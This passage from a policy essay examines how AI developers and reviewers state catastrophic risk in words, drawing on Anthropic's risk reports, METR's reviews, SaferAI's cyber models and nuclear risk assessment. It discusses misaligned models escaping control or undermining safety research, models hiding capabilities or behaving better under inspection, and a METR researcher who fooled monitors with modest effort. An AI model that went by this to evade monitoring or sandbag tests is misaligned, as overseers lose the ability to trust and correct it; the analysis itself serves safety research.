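Other fields have assigned numbers to such phrases, but the numbers differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. In European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect is one that affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. These limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so a reader who uses either one to interpret Anthropic's "very low" could misjudge the risk by that much.

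The one percentage in February's account of sabotage describes the size of the harm. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic prioritises forms of sabotage that could cause a very large increase in the chance of a global catastrophe, such as a proportional increase of 50% or more.

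The harm is therefore a change in a probability, and two assessors who agree about the chance of sabotage can still disagree about how much it matters. Suppose both put the chance of such sabotage at 1 in 1,000. One thinks sabotage would raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 20% to 30%, so the model adds 1 in 10,000 to that chance on average. The other thinks sabotage would raise it from 0.2% to 0.3%, so the model adds 1 in a million. Both could call the risk of sabotage very low while differing by a factor of 100 about how much the model adds to the risk of catastrophe.

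The event has also changed from one document to the next. In February, sabotage could come from innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as well as from dangerous goals. In April, Anthropic narrowed the event by excluding honest mistakes. It also left out dangers from outside customers, because only a small group of them had access to Mythos Preview. But it replaced later "catastrophic" outcomes with "significantly harmful" ones, which seems to widen the event. Anthropic may well be right that the risk was higher in April than in February, but a reader can't check this by comparing the two ratings.

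The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense. Anthropic's examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems, and it deals with California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in separate compliance documents. A Californian regulator can therefore learn little from the report's "very low" about the chance of the events that the state's law covers.

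For each danger, the February edition also assesses two levels of risk. The marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models. What Anthropic calls the "absolute" risk is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute risk is useful for deciding what rules the industry needs, but the industry's actual risk could be higher or lower, depending on how careful the other developers are.

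### The August calculation

Anthropic came much closer to writing down a risk function in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*. In the section on misalignment, the quantity to be estimated is the "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5 and Model 2. This is a residual risk, the harm that Anthropic would fail to stop, because the calculation includes the chance that safety measures work. It is not the inherent risk before any safety measures, as "unmitigated" could suggest.

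Anthropic splits this total by pathway and by origin. It lists eight pathways, which in general terms involve models that undermine safety research, help later models to misbehave, escape control, or interfere with other AI companies and governments. The total is then

*H* = *C* + *O* + *D*,

where *C* is the expected harm through the eight listed pathways from misalignment that arises by accident, *O* is the expected harm from such misalignment through any other pathway, and *D* is the expected harm from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered.

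*C* has three parts. One is the harm from kinds of misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The others come from severe misalignment that it has failed to notice, which might be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. Roughly speaking, the expected harm from each kind is a product of three factors:

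chance that it is present × expected harm if it is present × chance that nobody stops the harm.

Most of the factors have ratings in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Present | Harm if present | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm | Low, together with presence | Low |

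The rating for known misalignment is "high" because Anthropic has seen examples of it. The company finds them concerning but not catastrophic, and believes the models were mostly trying too hard to finish the task. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic claims only that the harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, so its case depends mainly on such misalignment being absent.

The evidence that Anthropic's models have no hidden misalignment depends on the first claim in the company's argument, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately undermine the company's tests and monitoring without leaving evidence. Finding no hidden misalignment after a long search is good evidence that there is none if the models can't do this, but much weaker evidence if they can. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument,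 along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

The arguments about *O* and *D* have less support. Anthropic considers its list of pathways sufficient because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could do damage. It considers deliberate misalignment unlikely because a saboteur would have to get past Anthropic's training and monitoring, and few people would have a motive to try.

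Rating each factor separately is still better than giving one overall rating, because a critic who thinks the safeguards would fail can dispute only the last factor. But the result is an expected harm, which is an average amount of damage, while people who talk about holding risk constant usually mean a probability.

A developer can reduce the expected harm from a deployment without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The developer then improves its emergency procedures, so that the same accident would kill only 10,000. The expected harm falls from 100 deaths to 1, but the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is still 1 in 10,000. The developer could use the better procedures to justify weaker filters, making such an event up to a hundred times more likely without raising the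 expected harm above the original 100 deaths.

### Low times low times low

Calling every factor in a risk estimate "low" leaves the size of their product very uncertain. Suppose "low" means anything from 1% to 10%. The product of three low factors could then be anywhere from 1 in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) to 1 in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Each factor has a tenfold range and the product has a thousandfold range, so two assessors could agree on every word of the argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

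The same exercise is possible for the August ratings. Let "high" mean 50% to 100%, "somewhat low" 10% to 30%, "low" 1% to 10%, and "very low" 0.1% to 1%. Measure harm as a fraction of one full-scale catastrophe, and assume that pervasive misalignment would cause a full-scale catastrophe if nobody stopped it, since that factor has no rating. (These ranges are invented, because Anthropic's ratings have no numbers.)

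| Kind of misalignment | Lowest expected harm | Highest expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.005% | 1% |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Total | 0.025% | 2.3% |

The highest total, 2.3%, is 92 times the lowest, 0.025%. On the same scale, the highest is "low" and the lowest is too small even for "very low". Given that range, it is not surprising that Anthropic thought the same evidence might support either "low" or "very low".

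Anthropic also calls the other two terms, *O* and *D*, low, but it adds them to the total without multiplying them by anything. If "low" meant 1% to 10% here too, *O* and *D* together would contribute between 2% and 20% of a full-scale catastrophe, which would be much larger than almost everything in the table. Anthropic presumably means something much smaller. In that case "low" has one meaning for a factor and another for a whole term, and readers have to guess both.

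Putting a number on each word wouldn't be enough either, because the factors depend on one another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic is right about covert capabilities. If it is right, the chance of hidden pervasive misalignment is 0.1%, and the chance that nobody would stop the resulting harm is 5%. If it is wrong, these chances are 10% and 80%. An assessor who averages each factor separately across the two cases gets 1.09% and 12.5%, and multiplies them to get about 0.14%. The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.1% × 5% + 0.1 × 10% × 80%, or about 0.8%, which is nearly six times as high. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because hidden misalignment is much more likely in the same case where the harm is much less likely to be stopped.

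The remedy is to judge each factor assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In this example, the safeguards have about a 74% chance of failing if a misaligned model has already escaped notice, and few people would call that "somewhat low".

### What METR has agreed to

METR has agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions, but often for its own reasons. It accepted the pilot's conclusion in October 2025. In March 2026, it published *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the original and revised versions of the report on Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

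METR was harsher about the February section on automated research, which argues that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field is very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the section's evidence adequately supported this. It kept that judgment in the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

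Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of 16 staff in which the lowest available answer was "under 50%". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 had ticked it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and reject its argument without contradiction, because METR also had non-public material from this review and an earlier one, as well as its own experience of testing models. Its agreement is therefore some evidence about the risk beyond what Anthropic's section provides. But the two assessors reached "very low" through different reasoning, and neither used a number that would show how close their judgments are.

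The difference in grounds is clearest in the review of the August rating for misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

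The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Assessors who call a risk low for different reasons may disagree about the next model. One assessor might think there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a 10% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Another might put these chances at 20% and 0.5%. Both get a total of 1 in 1,000 and can agree that the risk is low. If the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe whenever it is misaligned, the first assessor's total rises to 1% and the second's to 20%. METR's position resembles the second assessor's more than Anthropic's does, although Anthropic also argues in places that current models are not yet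 capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

In November, METR reviewed the August section on automated research, using a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer and a reviewer can therefore agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether the models have crossed a threshold meant to put the developer on alert.

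When a developer and a reviewer both call a risk low, they probably both think it is tolerable, but they may have different estimates of it and might disagree about another safety measure. The same applies to the pilot's reviewers.

### Other ways to state a risk

METR has also published its own assessment, the pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents used inside the companies between 16 February and 16 March. The assessment focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control.

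A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In its June progress report, METR (2026) concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. Assessors can use this as direct evidence about one factor, the chance that an attempt would succeed, even if they disagree about how often models would make an attempt.

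METR calls the result of the wider exercise a "statement bounding risk". A bound is a more modest claim than an estimate, because it gives only a level that the risk does not exceed. Bounds are also easier to combine. If three factors each have a probability of at most 10%, given that the earlier ones have happened, their product is at most 1 in 1,000, even if people disagree about how far below 10% each factor is. Anthropic's "low" could serve as such a bound if it came with an upper limit.

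METR prefers to assess companies rather than single models, and Anthropic describes its February edition as a risk assessment of the company's activities as a whole. Assessing a whole company makes sense for dangers inside it, where many models share the same monitoring and security. But a customer or regulator can't use a company-wide rating to determine which of two deployment plans is riskier.

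OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their policies on capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its two thresholds are High and Critical, and a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, the company has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Neither policy attaches a probability to "sufficiently" or "acceptable".

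OpenAI's definition of the event is much more precise than the plain meaning Anthropic relied on in February. But "High" in OpenAI's policy describes what a model can do, while "low" in Anthropic's reports describes the risk that remains after safeguards. Comparing the companies by these labels would therefore be misleading, because a model that OpenAI rates High and a model whose risk Anthropic rates low could be equally dangerous to release.

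### Whether developers should give numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has invited companies to quantify their beliefs, argues that existing safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. Anthropic's reasoning in February seems to depend on a number of some kind. After rating its risks as low, the company concluded that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Passing implies an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and calling the risk "very low" doesn't show whether the deployment was under that limit. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think the deployment passed, but a critic can't check them without knowing roughly what probability and what harm the company had in mind.

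There is still a reasonable case for describing the risk in words. Anthropic's evidence is a mixture of test results, experience with older models, and arguments about what a model could hide. No formula turns this into a probability, and a figure such as 0.3% would suggest a calculation that nobody had made. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar complaint, contrasting the real world with the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets". A number is also easier to repeat than its conditions, so newspapers would quote the 0.3% and leave out the event, the period and the baseline. And if regulators set a numerical limit, companies would be tempted to work backwards from it to their estimates.

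The supporting evidence may also be more useful to readers than the rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the August edition a moderately positive update overall, provided Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, even though the company had raised its misalignment rating and disclosed several failures. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. A reader who had expected no failures would have made a negative update. The details let both readers adjust their own estimates, which they could not have done from a figure alone.

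These are good objections to giving a single precise figure, but they are much weaker against giving a range. Anthropic could keep its words and add that "very low" means it judges the chance of a stated event over the next six months to be below 1 in 1,000. Nobody would mistake this for a measurement. A reviewer such as METR could then agree that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 but doubt that it was below 1 in 10,000, which is more informative than agreeing that it is very low. Readers could also tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

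Ranges would also expose inconsistencies. If a company gave a range for each factor in its argument, anyone could multiply them and compare the product with the overall rating. Some companies may see this as a reason to avoid ranges, but MIRI is asking them to make this kind of criticism possible.

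## How an agreed procedure could produce a shared number

People can agree to use a number without believing it is correct. For example, a divorcing couple who disagree about what their house is worth can agree beforehand to divide their property according to a surveyor's valuation. People who assess AI could similarly agree on how to calculate the chance of catastrophe from a deployment, then use the result for a particular purpose, whatever they each believe the chance to be. "At constant risk" would then mean that this calculated figure stays the same. American nuclear regulators have worked in roughly this way for decades.

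### Event trees and fault trees

In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list accident scenarios and combine the probabilities of the steps in each. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

For example, a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and the pumps need electricity. Suppose that a plant loses its connection to the grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start, and they share a fuel supply that has a 0.1% chance of being contaminated. (These numbers are invented.) In the fault tree, backup power fails if both generators fail to start or if the fuel is bad. The probabilities of independent causes joined by "and" multiply, so the chance that both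 generators fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. For causes joined by "or", it is easiest to calculate the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0014.

This result then goes into the event tree. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody reconnects the plant to the grid before the core overheats.

| After the plant loses the grid | Result | Frequency per year |
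|---|---|---|
| Backup power works | Safe | 0.05 × 0.9986, or about 5 in 100 |
| Backup power fails, but the grid returns in time | Safe | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.9, or 63 in a million |
| Backup power fails and the grid does not return in time | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1, or 7 in a million |

A real assessment adds up many such sequences. Even in this small one, the shared fuel supply causes about 70% of backup power failures, and an analyst who forgot it would get 2 in a million instead of 7.

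### How core damage frequency became a working number

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Rasmussen's team had almost no core melts to count, so it used event trees and fault trees for two American plants to combine records of how often pumps, valves and generators failed. It estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. In the executive summary, the NRC told the public that a hundred reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people.

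Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 Lewis's group praised the study's method and recommended using it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study greatly understated their uncertainty. The group also called the study's executive summary a poor description of its contents. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

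Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. The accident made the method look much better, but it did not confirm the 1 in 20,000 figure.

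One of the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986 was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Since that risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit came to about 5 in 10 million a year. To check it directly, an engineer has to model the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses people would receive. The NRC therefore used the frequency of core damage as a simpler stand-in, and in 1990 it accepted a target of no more than one case in 10,000 reactor-years. By the mid-1990s nearly every American plant had its own risk assessment.

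The NRC and plant owners now use core damage frequency in ordinary decisions. For example, under guidance the NRC issued in 1998, an owner who wants to test a pump less often calculates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage. The NRC will generally consider an increase below 1 in a million per reactor-year. It will consider an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000, and it normally rejects anything larger. Owners must also track the combined effect of their changes, so they can't hide a large increase in a series of small ones.

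A nuclear plant's owner and an inspector can disagree about how dangerous the plant is and still agree on whether a change meets the guideline. Engineering societies have written standards for the calculation, outside engineers review each plant's work against them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes the final decision. Many of the industry's opponents never believed the numbers, and the procedure did not require them to.

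### What the nuclear numbers left out

Rasmussen's team excluded sabotage. The NRC still deals with armed attack separately. It describes an attacking force that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, but doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Assessments have also had trouble with bad management, and with single causes that disable several reactors at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and three cores melted. The generators shared a weakness, like the fuel supply in the example.

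The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's estimate we would expect about one core melt in that time, but there have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. Counting Fukushima as a single accident makes the total three, and the chance of at least that many is about 8%. (Adding the partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, would raise the count again, so even the historical record depends on how one defines the event.)

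This test is somewhat unfair because the team studied two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and Rasmussen's figure gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The American record is compatible with his estimate, but also with one several times higher. The procedure gave people a number they could all use long before anyone could show that it was accurate.

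### Six steps from a test score to a dollar figure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a similar procedure for AI. It comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios. The categories of attacker, target and attack could combine in 560 ways, and the team modelled nine.
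2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI is of no real use to attackers.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on each quantity. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities.
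5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times over.

In the scenario that the team published in most detail, criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in their web software. They steal the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The estimate without AI is

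10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, such as getting in, gaining an administrator's powers and copying out the data. Each chance is between 50% and 90%. Some of the other figures are much less certain. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400. The team's range is 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 for attempts per group each year, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. But because the working is public, a critic who thinks there are 30 such groups can triple the answer and show that the disagreement is about the number of groups.

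To test its review process, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in this scenario, along with the reasons for them, and gave the altered version to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the team had warned the expert that some values might be false, and one objection was only that the estimates felt a little high.

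The team approached 43 human experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI on this scenario. They gave estimates, discussed them, and then gave new ones. To cover all nine scenarios cheaply, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

| AI available to the attackers | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of autumn 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
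| A model that solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

These figures for yearly damage come from the simulated experts, and each range should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and anyone who wanted to use them would first have to choose which group of experts to rely on.

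The simulated experts' estimates also implied, oddly, that in two of the nine scenarios attackers with the best AI of the time would do less damage than attackers with none. This was partly because the estimates allowed for AI tools getting in a skilled attacker's way. But part of the drop came from the procedure, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the team had used for the world without AI, which cut off the high values and pulled the average down.

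The calculation also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI model's capabilities, so it leaves out filters and restricted access. The wide and narrow plans from the running example contain the same model, so they would get the same figure. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards. A comparison of deployment plans would depend heavily on that factor. The output is also an average yearly loss from one type of attack, not a chance of catastrophe, and the team says that rare, extreme events need separate models.

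### Networks and bands

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying more on Bayesian networks, which SaferAI's team also uses. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence which others. Evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of all the connected ones. The paper's illustrative example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The paper doesn't propose a definite limit on risk.

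In their proposal, an expert's opinion counts as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of people will click on a phishing email written by AI, and the parties agree to count this opinion as 50 emails. A field trial then finds that 30 people out of 100 click. The updated estimate is (5 + 30) / 150, or about 23%. If the opinion had counted as 500 emails, the estimate would be about 13%. A few thousand more emails would bring the two estimates close together, so the parties would no longer need to agree on the weight given to the opinion. For catastrophes, there may be no observations, so the weight would continue to matter.

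*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), requires less precision. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarizes it, the assessor multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows if they do. If the three chances are 50%, 2% and 10%, the product is 1 in 1,000. The assessor only has to place the product in a broad band of odds, which a matrix then combines with a level of severity. If each band spanned a factor of ten or more, two assessors could agree even if one thought misuse twice as likely as the other, unless a boundary fell between their answers. But the bands are too coarse to show the effect of a filter that halves the risk.

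Of the three approaches, SaferAI's comes closest to a complete procedure, because it specifies who gives the estimates and how to combine them. The bands would probably be easiest to agree on. New data would improve the network in the phishing study the most, but its builders would have to agree on its structure first.

### Who models, who audits and who sets limits

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that mature industries often require companies to model their risks in line with international standards. For AI, nobody has settled who should do the modelling, who should audit it or how to share the results. They suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the modelling, and regulators compare the results with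 limits set in advance. They leave the limits to policymakers because how much risk to tolerate isn't a technical question.

This arrangement resembles American nuclear practice, in which a plant's owner calculates the risk and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the targets. The developer makes the first estimate, and it has both the most information and the most to gain from a low number, so the auditors need access to its evidence as well as its conclusions.

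All five fields also combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, a reactor's safety systems must still work after any single component fails, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine the two as well, but they point out that nobody can yet give firm guarantees about a system whose inner workings its developers don't understand. They recommend research into AI that can be proven safe. Until that research succeeds, an AI regulator would have to rely more on estimated probabilities than a nuclear regulator does.

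### Why developers use capability thresholds instead

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but accept that developers can evaluate capabilities much more reliably than risks. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, since regulators have the most legitimate claim to set them. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

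Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator will accept an added chance of up to 1 in 1,000 a year of a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. A panel of experts estimates that a model without safeguards adds 0.4 in 1,000 if it can solve tasks up to level 3 on some test, and 2 in 1,000 if it can solve level 4. The regulator could then require safeguards for any model that reaches level 4. Developers and critics can rerun the test, so they would have little to argue about when a new model appears, and they could raise their disagreements at the panel's next meeting. The NRC's target for core damage works in much the same way, as a checkable stand-in for the risk of death near a plant.

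Most companies' capability thresholds aren't based on such a risk limit. Jackson and colleagues find that the thresholds for cyberattacks tend to treat risk as either present or absent, and often don't specify whether the user is a beginner or an expert. A few contain numbers. The coding company Magic, for instance, set a threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's earlier policy proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped this. Such figures make a threshold easier to test, but on their own they don't show how much risk lies on either side of it.

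### What the parties would have to fix

A usable definition of the chance of catastrophe has to specify at least eight things. The table compares how American nuclear regulation and SaferAI's cyber models deal with them.

| What to fix | Core damage frequency | SaferAI's cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Severe damage to a reactor's core | Economic loss from a given type of attack |
| Window | One year of operation | One year |
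| Unit | One reactor | All attackers of one type, using AI of a given ability |
| Baseline | For a change, the plant before the change | A world in which AI is no real help to attackers |
| Evidence available | Plant records and industry-wide failure data | Mostly public data, and scores on two tests |
| Eliciting and pooling judgments | Written standards, with outside review | Set questions, with each expert weighted equally |
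| Unlisted scenarios | Safety margins outside the calculation | No allowance |
| Arbiter | The NRC | None |

The parties could borrow a legal definition of catastrophe to define the event. Both teams of engineers leave unlisted scenarios out of the number, but nuclear designers compensate with extra barriers and spare equipment. SaferAI's team acknowledges that a full model would include a term for unlisted causes, but sets it to zero for simplicity.

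For the wide plan, the parties might define the number as how much releasing the model would raise the chance that a single event kills at least 1,000 people in the following twelve months, compared with not releasing it. Five assessors with access to the developer's unpublished tests would each give an estimate. The parties would take the median and increase it by a fifth to account for unlisted scenarios. A regulator would settle any disputes.

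Suppose the five estimates are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 40 in 10,000. The median is 5, and the allowance raises it to 6. A developer who believes the right figure is 1 and a critic who believes it is 100 can both report that the agreed figure is 6, just as the divorcing couple can both report the surveyor's valuation. They can also check whether a new filter lowers the agreed figure.

If the parties had agreed to use the mean instead, the figure would be about 14 in 10,000. With a limit of 10 in 10,000, the deployment would pass under the median and fail under the mean. The mean gives weight to the assessor who said 40, who may be the only one to have noticed a real danger, but a single extreme estimate can distort it more easily than the median. Both rules are defensible, so the parties have to choose one before they see the estimates, because afterwards each side would know which rule favoured it.

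### Objections and replies

Nuclear engineers had few core melts to study, but they had failure records for thousands of pumps and valves. An AI model has no parts with such records, and a new version replaces it within months. But many of the steps around a model do produce data. Companies suffer ransomware attacks every day, and METR's researcher could behave badly on purpose and measure how often Anthropic's monitors missed it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics showed none, this would be strong evidence against the risk model. It also says that a real rise would be hard to trace to a particular level of AI ability, because AI and attackers' habits change at the same time.

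Near misses can also provide evidence. Partly because of the Lewis review, the NRC began to analyse incidents that could have led to core damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor. NRC analysts estimated that the added chance of core damage over the previous year was about 6 in 1,000. AI developers could do the same for cases in which a model gets out of a sandbox or a customer defeats a filter. This would work best for misuse and common kinds of misbehaviour. It is harder to say how close an incident came to a loss of human control.

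A more difficult objection is that an AI model, unlike a pump, might behave better when it is being inspected. If a model hides what it can do, every estimate based on its test scores will be too low at once, much as pumps that share a fuel supply can all fail together. SaferAI's methodology acknowledges this, and says that the chance of such an underestimate, once included in the risk model, would outweigh every other quantity.

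Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if the tests are sound, and a 1 in 100 chance if they are misleading. If there is a 10% chance that the tests are misleading, the total chance of catastrophe is about 11 in 10,000, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of misleading tests. If there is only a 1% chance that they are misleading, the total falls to about 2 in 10,000. Assessors who agree on every other figure could therefore reach totals that differ more than fivefold because they disagree about how likely the tests are to be misleading.

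The parties could set a fixed value in the procedure for the chance that the tests miss a concealed ability, as they can for unlisted scenarios. That would give them a shared number, but only because they had agreed not to argue about its most important part. Testers could get a better value by training some models to conceal an ability and counting how often the tests find it. This would be evidence, though a model that learned to hide abilities on its own might hide them better.

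Human attackers also adapt. If a filter blocks one approach, they try another, so the chance that the filter fails depends on what else they can try. Nuclear engineers avoided this problem by leaving sabotage out of their calculations, but an assessor of AI misuse can't, because deliberate attacks are what they are assessing. The nuclear precedent therefore supports using the method on accidents more strongly than on misuse.

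The last objection, also made against numerical risk ratings, is false precision. In 1975, for instance, the comparison with meteorites reached far more people than the error bounds did. Murray and colleagues reply that detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to publish the working, but it doesn't show that a regulator should base a decision on the result.

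A regulator could account for the uncertainty by applying its limit to the top of the range. If the limit on yearly damage were $1 billion, the ransomware scenario would pass on its most likely value but fail on its high estimate. A developer could then benefit from reducing the uncertainty as well as the risk, for instance by paying for better tests. The developer would also have a reason to prefer experts who state narrow ranges, so someone else should choose the experts.

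### What American audits and bills would settle

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Such standards usually govern who checks what inside a company, so they could help settle what evidence an auditor sees. They are much less likely to define the catastrophic event, set a baseline or specify how to pool estimates. Two companies with different procedures for calling a risk low could therefore both pass an audit if each followed its own procedure.

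Proposals in Congress would do more to supply the missing arbiter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major ones, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make more evidence available. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the regulator would have to decide what is safe enough, though it could do that without putting a number on the risk. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

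A new regulator could settle the remaining items later through its own rules, as the NRC did. The NRC set its first safety goals eleven years after Rasmussen's study and its target for core damage four years after that.

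## Comparing safety measures when assessors disagree

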